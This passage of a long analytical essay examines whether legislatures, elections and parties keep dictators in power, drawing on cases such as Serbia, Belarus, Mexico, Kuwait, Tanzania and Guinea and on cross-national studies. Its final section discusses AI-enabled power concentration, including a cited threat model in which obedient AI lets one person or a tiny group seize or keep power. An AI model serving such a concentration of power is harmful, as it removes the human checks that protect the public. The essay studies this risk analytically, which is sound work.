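| Opposition before the vote | Held seats in parliament and ran cities | Leading candidates in jail or abroad |
| Largest crowd | More than 500,000 | About 200,000 |
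| Strikes | Miners held out and threatened the power supply | Faded within weeks |
| Security forces | Mostly stood aside | Stayed loyal |
| Russia | Foreign minister met Koštunica on 6 October | Offered police and money to the ruler |

### An officer's decision

Police officers have a coordination problem of their own. Suppose an officer who obeys an order to attack gains 10 if the ruler survives, but loses 20 if the ruler falls and a new government prosecutes him. If he refuses, he loses 30 if the ruler survives and gains 5 if the ruler falls. With a probability p that the ruler survives, he obeys if

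10p − 20(1 − p) > −30p + 5(1 − p),

which means if p is above about 0.38. But p depends partly on what other officers do. If each expects the rest to obey, they all obey and the ruler survives, and if each expects the rest to refuse, the ruler falls. A ruler who could police crowds with machines would have less reason to worry about this.

In Serbia, officers had many reasons to think that Milošević would lose power. He had lost several wars, even the official count put him second, and they had just watched the police retreat from the mines. Officers in Belarus knew that Lukashenko had a powerful ally next door. Those who had beaten prisoners also had more to fear from a new government.

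Russian support cannot be the whole explanation. The police had already obeyed the harshest orders before Putin announced his reserve force, although they may have expected him to help. The opposition in Belarus also had no mayors or members of parliament who could negotiate with commanders. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

Belarus also fits poorly with a model by Kricheli and others that Gehlbach and colleagues summarise. In the model, harsh repression makes protest rarer but more likely to succeed, because people who protest despite the danger show how strongly they oppose the regime. Belarusians showed their opposition very clearly, but the police did not act on it.

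### How dangerous are elections for autocrats?

Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, studied 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008. They counted a regime as broken down if a different group took power, whether or not the country became a democracy. Elections for the top executive post took place in 10% of the years they studied, but in 35% of the years in which a regime broke down. By these figures, regimes broke down in about 18% of years with such an election and about 4% of other years.

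To separate the immediate danger from any later benefit, they gave each election two effects, one that halves every year and one that halves every eight years. In their simplest model, the combined effect on the log-odds of breakdown is

2.11 × 2^(−t) − 0.93 × 2^(−t/8),

where t is the number of years since the last election. The table converts this into odds.

| Years since the election | Odds of breakdown, compared with a similar regime without elections |
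|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as high |
| 1 | 1.2 times as high |
| 2 | 0.8 times as high |
| 5 | 0.6 times as high |
| 10 | 0.7 times as high |

The pattern appears only when several parties can legally compete. Elections without competition, like those in the Soviet Union, had no such effect, but there were fewer of them to study.

An election might coincide with a regime's breakdown without causing it. In March 1982 the military government's candidate won Guatemala's presidential election amid allegations of fraud, and officers seized power within weeks. The election may have provoked the coup, or the army may already have been splitting over the choice of candidate.

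Knutsen and colleagues therefore looked at elections in other autocracies. A ruler whose neighbours are all holding elections may hold one because of regional fashion or foreign pressure rather than trouble at home. When the researchers used only the variation in elections that was linked to elections in other autocracies, elections still raised the risk of breakdown in the short run. They also adjusted for instability in neighbouring countries, which might otherwise have explained the result.

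The long-run benefit is much less certain. The estimates in these tests pointed in the same direction but were usually too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Regimes that survive an election may also have been stronger to begin with, which would make elections look more stabilising than they are.

### Why would a ruler accept the risk?

Knutsen and colleagues suggest that patient rulers accept a dangerous election year in return for safer years later. Elections show where opponents live, give the ruling party practice at mobilising its supporters, and may make the regime look more legitimate.

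Suppose a regime without elections has a 5% chance of falling each year, and holding an election raises this to 12% for that year and lowers it to 3% in each later year. After three years, a regime that held one election has about an 83% chance of having survived, compared with 86% for a regime that held none. After five years, the regime that held the election is slightly ahead, at about 78% to 77%. But if it has to hold an election every four years, it never catches up.

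This is a problem for the theory, because many autocracies hold elections every four or five years. In one of their more flexible models, Knutsen and colleagues estimate that the benefit outweighs the danger only after about six years, though in other versions this happens sooner. They note that rulers can reduce the danger by holding presidential and parliamentary elections together, as almost all autocracies with presidential elections do.

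Some rulers may misjudge their chances. Milošević was confident he would win, and his success against the protests of 1996–97 may have misled him. Others may have no safe way to stop holding elections, since cancelling an expected election can also set off a revolt.

### Recent stolen elections

Protest after a disputed election can still bring down a government. In October 2020, while protests continued in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan held an election that many voters thought the winners had bought. The next night, a crowd seized the parliament building. The police withdrew, the election commission annulled the result, and the president resigned ten days later.

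Venezuela's opposition had better evidence of fraud than Serbia's but could not split the army. In July 2024 the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 51% of the vote, but never published results by polling station. Opposition volunteers had collected printed tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed their candidate, Edmundo González, winning about 67%. Protests broke out across the country the day after the election. The military command declared its loyalty to Maduro, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people. González fled to Spain in September. Maduro stayed in office until January 2026, when American forces captured him in Caracas. Even then the military command backed his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of González.

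In Tanzania, President Samia Suluhu Hassan officially won almost 98% of the vote in October 2025, after the authorities had kept both of her main challengers off the ballot. People began protesting on election day, before there was a result to dispute, so they were reacting more to the exclusion of her rivals than to a false count. The government cut off the internet and sent in the army. The security forces stayed united, and they killed hundreds of people, according to reports received by the UN's human rights office.

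As a precaution, Uganda's government shut down the internet two days before the January 2026 election and put soldiers on the streets. The army's commander is the son of the president, Yoweri Museveni. The official result gave Museveni about 72% of the vote. His main opponent, the singer Bobi Wine, rejected the result and went into hiding, and the protests that followed were small and scattered.

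## What the cases share, and whether institutions keep dictators in power

The table compares the cases by whom the ruler needed, what the institution did, and what happened when that need changed. It includes Chinese surveillance because a ruler can use it for some of the same purposes as an institution.

| Case | Whom the ruler needed | What the institution did | What happened when the need changed | Strength of the evidence |
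|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Politburo | Senior party colleagues | Let them watch the leader and share in decisions | Stalin mostly stopped calling formal meetings, and his successors resumed them | Detailed archives, but no separate measure of Stalin's power |
| Mexico | Ambitious politicians | Promised them careers and made leaving look hopeless | The party had less to offer after 1982, some politicians left, and it lost in 2000 | Good on careers, weaker on landslides |
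| Jordan | Islamists and East Bank families | Gave Islamists ministries and let notables distribute favours | The king changed the voting rules against Islamists | Surveys and the order of events |
| Kuwait | Merchants, then citizens loyal against Iraq | Let deputies block laws and question ministers | Emirs closed it three times and reopened it twice | Strong on deputies' votes, weak on why emirs wanted an assembly |
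| Soviet bloc and North Korea | Local officials and an obedient public | Tested officials and hid discontent | Soviet leaders allowed contests in 1989, and opponents saw their own numbers | Good Soviet archives, almost nothing from North Korea |
| China's congresses | Local officials and business people | Passed on complaints and rewarded executives | As Xi grew stronger, the congress ended the presidential term limit | Good surveys, mostly from before Xi |
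| Vietnam | Provincial leaders | Questioned ministers and tested officials' popularity | Too early to tell under To Lam | Experiments on delegates, but not on the regime's survival |
| Chinese surveillance | Police and informants | Helped police find opponents without an institution | Welfare grew more slowly, but the congresses kept meeting | Comparisons between counties and cities |
| Kenya | Foreign donors | Satisfied them with multiparty elections | Moi conceded less once he knew how little they would insist on | Clear timing, but protesters wanted the same change |
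| Serbia and Belarus | Police and soldiers | Gave protesters a date and a shared grievance | Milošević's police stood aside, and Lukashenko's did not | Two cases with many differences |

In most of these cases, an institution restrained the ruler only while the people in it or backing it could hurt him. Rulers who no longer needed an institution usually weakened it instead of abolishing it. Stalin, for example, left the Politburo's rules almost unchanged but met with whomever he liked. Kuwait's emirs did close their assembly, but it could bring down ministers, which made it more trouble for them than most legislatures are for a ruler.

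Magaloni points out that posts and money alone do not make a promise believable. This helps explain why the bargain lasted longer in Mexico, where the party controlled appointments, than in Jordan, where the king changed the voting system within four years of the Islamists' success.

Soviet elections fit the pattern least well. No group of allies seems to have depended on them, yet they continued for half a century, perhaps partly out of habit. Kuwait also fits poorly, because its assembly returned after foreign crises rather than when the emirs were short of money.

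Elections served different purposes in different countries. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators use them to gather information, discipline bureaucrats, realign their coalitions or project strength, but not to let the population replace them. Soviet elections disciplined local officials, while Mexico's projected strength and gave unhappy factions a way out. But rulers cannot always control an election's effects, and Milošević lost power through an election he had called to strengthen himself.

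These cases cannot show whether institutions prolong a dictator's rule, because nobody knows how long the same rulers would have lasted without them. Researchers have tried to answer that question by comparing many dictatorships.

### Time in office

A dictator can fall while the regime survives, as Khrushchev did, and a regime can be replaced by another dictatorship rather than a democracy. An institution may make one of these outcomes less likely and another more likely.

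The simplest test is how long individual rulers last. Gandhi and Przeworski analysed every authoritarian ruler in power between 1946 and 1996 and found that those whose legislatures included parties stayed longer. They attribute this to co-optation.

Boix and Svolik's working paper also finds that rulers with a legislature lasted longer, 8.47 years compared with 6.06 for those without one. Their risk of losing power in a coup was about one-eighth as high. The difference in time served is much smaller than the difference in coup risk, perhaps because rulers also leave office in ways that a legislature does not prevent, such as dying of old age or reaching the end of a fixed term, as Mexico's presidents did.

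Boix and Svolik's model also predicts that rulers who share power through institutions will be less vulnerable to economic downturns. When revenue collapses, allies who can see the accounts know the ruler is not cheating them, so they have less reason to rebel. The data on rulers' time in office support this prediction too. Testing this prediction is more demanding than testing whether rulers with legislatures last longer, though a ruler who was secure for some other reason might also survive a recession better.

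Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, report much larger differences for whole regimes. On average, dictatorships with neither a party nor a legislature lasted three and a half years. Those with at least one party lasted eight and a half years, and those with a party and a legislature lasted eighteen.

These averages probably exaggerate the institutions' effect, because a regime that falls in its second year has had little time to create any. Suppose every regime has a 10% chance of falling each year, and each one that survives five years opens a legislature that has no effect on its survival. Regimes with a legislature would still last about 15 years on average, and those without one about three.

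Regimes acquire institutions as they age. According to Ezrow and Frantz, about 20% of dictatorships have neither a party nor a legislature in their first year, compared with 11% in their last. They infer that rulers find the institutions useful, but long-lived regimes also had more time to create them. Only four of the 236 regimes in power between 1946 and 2009 had neither institution at any point, so there are very few examples of what happens without them.

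### Which coups do institutions prevent?

*Political Institutions and Coups in Dictatorships* (Kim and Sudduth 2021) divides coups by what the plotters want. In a reshuffling coup, members of the ruling group replace the leader but keep the regime, as Argentina's officers did in the early 1970s. A regime-changing coup replaces the whole ruling group and its rules, as when officers overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969.

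Using data on 118 countries from 1946 to 2010, Kim and Sudduth found fewer attempts at reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the regime, where there were parties and legislatures. They found no meaningful difference in attempts at regime-changing coups. Sudduth adds that the estimates were precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect on regime-changing attempts, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

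Kim and Sudduth's explanation is that a minister who thinks the leader is incompetent or greedy can use a party committee to find out what is going on, gather support and perhaps remove him without soldiers. A colonel who wants to abolish the monarchy cannot do that through the king's parliament. Plotters like him usually have no place in the institutions and may resent the people who do. Parties can also mobilise supporters against a coup, but Kim and Sudduth think the resentment roughly offsets this.

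Reshuffling coups made up less than 38% of the total. Suppose a group of countries would have 100 coup attempts without institutions, 38 of them reshuffling coups. If parties and legislatures prevented half of those, there would still be 81 attempts.

This is hard to reconcile with Boix and Svolik's eightfold difference, because a legislature cannot reduce the overall risk that much if most coups are of a kind it does not affect. The results may differ partly because Boix and Svolik studied how rulers lost office, while Kim and Sudduth counted coup attempts, including failed ones. But the eightfold figure probably overstates how much a legislature protects a ruler.

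Fewer coups do not necessarily make the leader safer, either. Allies who can vote a leader out have less need of a coup, but the leader still loses office. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 through the party's own committees, so the institution was a danger to him even if it protected the regime from something more violent.

### Guinea and Tanzania

Succession tests a regime more than an ordinary year does. Meng classifies 44% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 as not peaceful. Ezrow and Frantz find that parties and legislatures help regimes survive leadership changes, partly by making power more likely to pass according to established procedures.

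Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Guinea with Tanzania. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, an assembly that met regularly and elections on schedule. Guinea's regime still collapsed when its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984. The army seized power before the party had settled on a successor, then disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

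Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 and handed over to a successor he had chosen. The same party still governs.

Meng's explanation is that Tanzania had rules that gave other people power. During Nyerere's presidency, the constitution gained a two-term limit and a rule that the vice-president takes over if the president dies. Tanzanian presidents have also kept the main cabinet posts filled and seldom changed their vice-presidents. Guinea's constitution had no term limit or clear succession procedure. Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and he soon replaced any defence minister he appointed.

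A leader who can create an institution can usually abolish it, so Meng argues that a rule restrains the leader only if it changes who has power. A defence minister controls money and appointments and can build a following in the army. A vice-president gives other members of the elite someone to unite behind if the president breaks his promises. An assembly that merely endorses the president's decrees, as Touré's did, gives nobody the means to resist him.

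By Meng's count, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008 and a legislature 85% of the time. (Sudduth's figures are somewhat lower, probably because they come from different data.) Since these institutions are so common, merely having them cannot explain much of why some regimes last and others do not. Many of the parties are also weak. In *Accessing the State*, a working paper, Meng reports that almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes did not outlive their founder's death or departure.

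Tanzania's succession rule worked again in March 2021, when President John Magufuli died and his vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over. The rule did not make the regime popular, as the protests and killings around the 2025 election showed.

Other differences between the two countries may matter as much as the rules. Nyerere led the party for five years after handing over the presidency, so he could help his successor, whereas Touré died suddenly. Tanzania's soldiers had also mutinied in 1964, after which Nyerere disbanded the army and built a new one with close ties to the party. Guinea's officers may have been freer to act than Tanzania's.

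Meng also describes China as a highly institutionalised dictatorship whose constitution stands above its leader. That was a reasonable description of the formal rules, but Xi had the term limit removed from the constitution in 2018, when nobody with enough power was ready to defend it.

### Parties and the way out of dictatorship

Ruling parties may help a dictatorship last, but they may also make it easier for members of the regime to give it up. In *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, Wright and Escribà-Folch (2011) studied authoritarian regimes in 108 countries from 1946 to 2002 and separated those that became democracies from those that gave way to another dictatorship. They found that regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship, while regimes with parties were more likely to become democracies.

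One argument is that a party can protect the old elite after a transition to democracy. Generals and ministers who expect to lose everything under democracy have good reason to fight the change. If they belong to a party that can win seats in the new parliament, they can defend their interests there, so conceding is less dangerous.

One version of the analysis excluded regimes built around a single person. Among the remaining regimes, the chance of becoming a democracy in a given year was 0.6% with no parties, 0.8% with one and 3.1% with several. If those rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 6%, 8% and 27%.

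Mexico shows what a former ruling party can keep. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, but it won the largest share of the vote for the lower house of Congress in 2003 and regained the presidency in 2012. Its leaders could not have known this in 2000, but they knew they still had a national organisation and millions of voters.

The figures do not prove that legalising parties causes democracy. A regime that is already losing control may legalise opposition parties because protesters demand it, and then fall for the same reason. Wright and Escribà-Folch tried to allow for influence in both directions, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about what affects parties without directly affecting democratisation.

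### Why the comparisons may mislead

All these studies face the problem of endogeneity, because rulers choose their institutions. Suppose there are 200 dictators. Half are secure, with a 5% chance of losing power each year, and half are insecure, with a 20% chance. Legislatures have no effect on these chances, but secure rulers are more willing to risk having one, so 80 secure rulers and 40 insecure ones open a legislature. On average, 10% of the rulers with legislatures will lose power each year, compared with about 16% of those without. A researcher who cannot tell which rulers were secure might conclude that legislatures reduce the risk by more than a third.

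The same error can also make a useful institution look slightly harmful. Suppose a legislature really does halve a ruler's risk of losing power, but insecure rulers are more likely to open one, so 80 insecure rulers and 20 secure ones do. Each year, 8.5% of the rulers with legislatures will fall, compared with 8% of those without.

Researchers can adjust for factors such as national income or whether the ruler is an army officer, but they cannot easily measure how secure a ruler felt when he decided to open a parliament.

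### Pepinsky's objection

Thomas Pepinsky doubts whether better statistics would be enough. In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), he reviews three prominent books on ruling parties and argues that they neglect the possibility that authoritarian institutions are by-products of deeper political, social and economic relations and have little effect of their own.

In a hypothetical country, the army, a few business families and the ruler are each strong enough to hurt the others. They agree to divide the benefits of power and set up a legislature in which each has seats. The country stays calm for twenty years because each side can punish the others, though a researcher might credit the legislature. If the army later became strong enough to rule alone, the agreement would break down with or without a legislature. Opening a similar legislature in a country where the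 army was already dominant would achieve nothing.

Pepinsky (2014), in *Authoritarianism*, also concludes that the same institution will do very different things in different regimes. This is a problem for statistical studies. A dataset that records only whether a legislature exists gives the same score to Kuwait's assembly, which blocked public borrowing for years, and the Supreme Soviet, which approved whatever the leadership submitted. An average over the two may not describe either.

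He still wants researchers to compare countries, because people who know one country well tend to overestimate how much its peculiarities matter, and only comparison can correct this. He complains that researchers can see institutions easily but often lack a precise theory of why those institutions should matter. Detailed country studies have the opposite weakness, because the conflicts they describe are hard to compare across countries.

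Boix and Svolik's own evidence partly supports him. They estimate that dictatorships with diversified exports, where more people have wealth of their own, were much more likely to create a legislature than those that depended on a single export.

If the distribution of wealth helps determine which rulers open legislatures, it may also determine which rulers survive. The legislature could then reflect the balance of power without itself helping the ruler stay in office.

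Oil has no significant effect, which complicates this argument. Oil may also pay for the favours that keep deputies cooperative, as in Kuwait. Dependence on one export may instead reflect something else, such as poverty or a small economy, that itself makes legislatures less likely.

### What defenders of institutions can reply

Boix and Svolik agree with Pepinsky that the balance of power comes first, but in their model a council can keep one ruler in power when an equally powerful ruler without a council would fall.

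Their theory also implies that the bias in the data may work against their conclusion. A ruler who hardly needs allies is less likely to open a legislature and is also harder to overthrow, as Stalin was after the purges. If many rulers without legislatures were strong for this reason, they should have lasted longer than rulers with legislatures, but they fell sooner. This is a good reply if rulers without legislatures were mostly strong, but not if many were officers who had just seized power and lost it before they could build any institutions.

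The working paper *Institutions as Insurance* gives a reason to expect many weak rulers in that group. A ruler who is likely to be overthrown soon has little to gain from an institution that takes years to become useful.

The experiments in Vietnam avoid much of this difficulty, because the balance of power was the same for delegates with web pages and those without. But they tested how delegates behave, not whether the National Assembly keeps the party in power, which is what Pepinsky would want to know.

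To study rulers' survival in power, researchers look for events that rulers do not control, as Knutsen and colleagues did with elections in other autocracies. *Institutions as Insurance* uses the deaths of leaders. A heart attack can come in a good year or a bad one, so comparing a country before and after such a death avoids the problem that rulers often fall because things are already going badly.

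But even when a ruler's death is random, finding that countries with a succession rule cope better does not show that the rule is the reason, because those countries may differ in other ways. Tanzania and Guinea, for example, differed in their armies as well as their constitutions.

Another reply is that institutions can change the balance of power that produced them. Meng's argument about vice-presidents and defence ministers depends on this. A president might appoint a defence minister to satisfy the army, and five years later the minister might have enough followers to prevent his own dismissal. Kuwaiti deputies similarly built up voting blocs and loyal constituents over decades. Pepinsky could answer that the followers and constituents are the real source of strength, which is true, but the minister and the deputies might never have acquired them without the post or the seat.

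### Looking at the people instead of the legislature

Newer research looks more closely at how rulers treat particular allies. Baturo and Olar (2026) argue that the usual measures, such as whether a regime has institutions for co-opting elites or whether the ruler has purged them, are too coarse to show how autocrats manage the people around them. They study dismissals and reshuffles as well as purges, and conclude that autocrats' survival relies on more mundane management than most accounts suggest.

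A ruler worried about a popular interior minister could make him minister of agriculture. The minister keeps his salary but loses control of the police. A dataset on purges and parliaments would miss this, because nobody was purged and the legislature did nothing. If much of a ruler's security comes from decisions like this, researchers may have credited legislatures with security that came from appointments.

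Reshuffling may also protect a leader while weakening the regime. Touré kept changing his defence ministers, so none had long to build a following, and he held power from independence in 1958 until he died. But he left no obvious successor with a secure position of his own, and the army took over within days.

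## Would a ruler with advanced AI keep these institutions?

A minister becomes dangerous to a ruler when soldiers or officials will follow him. If machines did the work of those soldiers and officials, the ruler would have fewer people to watch, reward or reshuffle.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI could do these people's jobs and obeyed one person, that person could govern with far fewer human supporters. Eventually the ruler might replace even close allies.

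AI already does some of a government's office work. In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies, approved 32 AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation for its cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The premise also requires AI that is better than top human experts at governing and fighting, robots that can replace soldiers and police, and a state that gives them these jobs.

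Rulers still need people willing to shoot protesters. After the 2022 protests, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to find women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

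No ruler has yet governed with only a handful of human supporters, so there is no direct evidence of what such a ruler would do with a parliament. The evidence comes from rulers who needed many people, so any conclusion about one who needs few is an inference.

### What a ruler gains by needing fewer people

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists developed, describes a government by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's supporters. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs.

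Gehlbach and colleagues present a simple version. Suppose the government has revenue of 100 and the ruler needs the support of 100 out of 1,000 eligible people. A challenger who also needs 100 supporters can promise each of them 1. But after winning, the challenger will keep whichever 100 of the 1,000 he likes best, so a supporter who changes sides has only a 1 in 10 chance of staying in the group, and the promise is worth 0.1. The ruler can match it by paying 100 people 0.1 each, which leaves him with 90.

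Now suppose AI lets anyone govern with 10 supporters. A challenger can promise each of them 10, but the chance of staying in the group is now 1 in 100, so the promise is still worth 0.1. The ruler pays ten people 0.1 each and keeps 99. In general, a ruler with revenue R who needs W of S eligible people keeps

R(1 − W/S).

The ten who remain earn no more than before, because 990 other people could take their places. Gehlbach and colleagues think this helps explain why personal dictators can rob and repress even their own inner circle and still survive.

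The theory takes as given the size of each group and the institutions that determine it, so it can show how much a ruler would save by needing fewer people, but not whether he would then close the parliament.

The simple model also makes the ruler look safer than he might be, because no supporter in it will desert a ruler who pays the going rate. But in the example a challenger needs only ten supporters too, and the main worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power. A real ruler with ten allies could be richer than before without being any more secure.

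### Power-sharing

AI threatens power-sharing more directly than it threatens the other reasons for keeping these institutions. In the Boix–Svolik model, machines that obeyed the ruler would add to his power. His allies would become unable to replace him even while he still needed them, and from then on a council that showed them the accounts would not help them.

But in Myerson's model, a council helps only rulers of middling power. Some automation could therefore make a council more useful to a weak ruler, and further automation could make it useless. This is an inference from a simple model, but if it holds, a ruler who sets up a council while adopting AI may not keep it for long.

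Allies may also foresee that machines will replace them, and rebel first. Suppose a general's post is worth 5 a year and he expects to keep it for ten years, so loyalty is worth 50. A coup has a 40% chance of winning him 100 and otherwise leaves him with nothing, so it is worth 40, and he stays loyal. If he learns that machines will replace him in three years, loyalty is worth only 15, and he has good reason to rebel while he still has troops. The ruler can promise to keep him on, but nobody could enforce that promise once the machines were in place.

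A ruler in this position might let the generals sit on a body that must approve each step of automation. They would have real power as long as they kept their troops, but they would have to use it to block automation entirely, because once automation had replaced their troops, they could not defend their seats.

The ruler could also reassure them by repressing the opposition. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) describes what happened when dictators opened their economies to private business. Party officials and officers feared that newcomers would dilute their influence. Where these insiders were strong, rulers often repressed the opposition to show that they were still on the insiders' side. Mexico's presidents, for example, turned on opponents they had long tolerated. Kaire suspects that AI may have similar effects. If so, a ruler might respond to nervous generals by cracking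 down on their rivals instead of giving them a council.

### Co-optation

Rulers make concessions to outsiders partly because they need those people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and finds that elites often gave people the vote for such reasons. Most European countries passed universal suffrage around the time of major wars, when governments wanted large armies and higher taxes. Industrialists later needed educated workers. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, elites would have less to gain by sharing power.

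This argument concerns democracies, but it also applies to an autocrat's concessions. In Gandhi and Przeworski's theory, a ruler with oil needs less cooperation and so offers opponents less say over policy. Income from AI could have the same effect if the ruler controlled it. Von Knebel notes that people disagree about how closely data and computing power resemble oil. The statistical evidence is also mixed. Dictatorships that depend on a single export have been less likely to create legislatures, but oil exporters have not.

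Von Knebel thinks that elites who did not need people's work might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be very stable because people would support them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a grimmer possibility in which elites stop paying for public education and have no reason to support incomes for displaced workers, but presents this outcome as extreme and unlikely.

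The answer probably depends on whether people can still threaten the ruler. Armed drones may become cheap enough for rebels to own, and von Knebel says appeasing the public would then still make sense. But a ruler can appease people with money, which does not require a parliament. Kuwait's oil-rich emirs had an assembly partly because they wanted their citizens' loyalty against Iraq, but a ruler with an automated army might worry less about loyalty.

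A ruler with advanced AI could still use seats in parliament as rewards. A seat in China's national congress appears to raise the profits of the holder's company at little cost to the treasury, and AI would not make that prestige less valuable to an executive. A ruler might therefore keep a parliament to hand out honours long after he had stopped using it to negotiate policy.

### Information

The Soviet Union's planners could not process enough information to run an economy from Moscow. Von Knebel thinks AI could process enough for future autocrats to do so, and that they might even benefit from having all their data in one place.

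Deputies' routine work may be the easiest to replace. A resident who wants a road repaired has no reason to hide it, and could report it through a government app instead of to a deputy. But officials also need a reason to act on the complaint. Manion argues that Chinese officials respond to deputies because they fear unrest. If the ruler could easily put down any protest, officials might leave the road unrepaired with or without a parliament.

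Hidden opposition is harder for a ruler to measure. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect frightened citizens and self-interested officials to keep distorting the data however powerful AI becomes. They add that companies exaggerate how well their products work.

Part of this objection weakens if AI replaces officials, because they falsify reports to protect their careers and an AI would have no career to protect. Citizens would still hide their opinions, but a parliament does little to solve that, since deputies in China and Vietnam cannot safely report on who opposes the party either.

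AI advisers can also miss information that nobody gives them. The UAE's system makes its recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". If the people who approve the sources leave out bad news, the ruler will get a quick and thorough analysis that omits it. An outspoken deputy could raise a subject that nobody had thought to include. A parliament has this advantage only if its members are free to bring bad news, and a ruler who no longer fears his allies may not tolerate that.

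### Signalling strength

The election landslides that kept Mexican politicians loyal depended on a party organization with thousands of willing workers. If a ruler no longer needed such people to govern, their obedience would be weaker evidence that he could stay in power. Opponents would pay more attention to whether his machines worked, which he could demonstrate with a military exercise.

A landslide election win also adds little when everyone already thinks the ruler is safe. It could still discourage opponents by making each of them feel alone, as Soviet elections did, but censoring the news could have much the same effect.

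On the other hand, elections would be less dangerous to hold. Milošević fell after a stolen election partly because his police stood aside. A crowd would have less chance of winning over machines that obeyed every order regardless of what other officers did. A ruler might then keep elections because they could no longer hurt him. No existing study tests this, because no recent disputed election has been policed by machines.

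### Foreign pressure

Foreign governments can ask a ruler to hold elections no matter how many soldiers the ruler employs. But American pressure was already weakening for reasons unrelated to AI, as Rubio's order to diplomats showed. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the US government fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. That may make American officials less willing to defend parliaments elsewhere, or less persuasive when they do.

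AI could give foreigners a new kind of leverage over a ruler. Carvalho warns that a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, may come to supply AI that other economies cannot do without. They could impose the equivalent of a national strike by denying access. A ruler whose government ran on foreign AI might depend on the supplier as Moi depended on foreign donors.

An AI supplier with leverage over a ruler might not use it to ask for elections. Kenya's donors had plenty of leverage and settled for very little. An AI company would presumably care more about payment, and its home government might prefer military bases or minerals. Foreign influence over autocrats could therefore grow while foreign demands for elections disappeared.

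### Who inherits the machines

Even a ruler who needs few allies will die, and someone must then take control of the machines. Choosing that person could be more dangerous than an ordinary succession. An heir who gets access early may not wait, as in Qatar in 1995, when the emir's son overthrew him. If nobody else has access, the ruler's death could start a fight among the few people in a position to seize control.

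A body with an accepted right to name the next ruler would reduce both dangers. It could be small, like a royal family council or the Politburo, and it would not need elections. But its decision would count only if the machines obeyed the person it named. In Tanzania, the vice-president could take over in 2021 because soldiers and officials accepted the rule of succession. With advanced AI, the machines would have to follow the rule too, and a ruler who could change their instructions at any time could cancel it.

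Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the possibility that rulers could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. A ruler who expected this might not care much about a successor. This idea is one of the most speculative steps in the argument, because it assumes that AI could govern for a dead ruler and that living people could not stop it.

### The claim to a right to rule

Most rulers want the public to accept their right to rule. This saves money on repression, because people who accept a government need less policing. Machines work without any such acceptance, so automation would make legitimacy less useful in practice.

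Rulers seem to seek approval even when they are in little danger, though. Qatar's emir could probably have ended elections to the Shura Council by decree, but he held a referendum instead. International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum ends Shura Council elections* (2024) reports a turnout of 84%.

Most people under autocracy are also used to elections. According to Re: Russia's summary of V-Dem's figures, 3.8 billion people live in electoral autocracies and 2.3 billion in closed ones. A ruler who abolished multiparty elections would have to justify his power in some other way, such as through religion, war or economic success. AI might help with the last of these if it made the country rich.

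### Keeping a parliament that does nothing

AI makes a parliament less necessary and also safer to abolish. An obedient parliament costs very little, whereas closing one is a public act that gives opponents something to protest about. Suppose a parliament costs 1 unit of money a year, and closing it carries a 5% chance of unrest that would cost the ruler 400. The expected cost of closing it is 20, so the ruler would need twenty years of savings to break even. If AI reduced the cost of dealing with unrest to 40, the expected cost would fall to 2, and the ruler would break even in two years.

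Still, for a ruler who keeps 99% of a country's revenue, abolishing the parliament to save the other 1% a year is hardly worth the trouble. He is much more tempted to abolish it when it obstructs him, as Kuwait's did.

A recent change in Qatar fits this reasoning. The country ended legislative elections but kept the council, with appointed members. ABC News' *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections* describes a council that drafts laws and approves budgets but has no influence over defence, security or the economy.

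The UAE is adopting AI quickly and has so far added it to its existing councils. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that an AI system would advise the cabinet and a committee of ministers from January 2026. By April 2026 the government planned to move half its federal operations to AI agents within two years. The government renamed the committee of ministers the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development and kept the vice-president as its chair, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

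These are bodies of ministers rather than legislatures, and the UAE's rulers still need many people. The changes show that a government can adopt AI without closing its councils, but they don't show what it would do if the ministers became unnecessary.

### The people who run the AI

A ruler who replaced his generals with machines would depend on whoever kept the machines running. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* points out that even autonomous forces would need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Carvalho asks who would control the people who control the AI.

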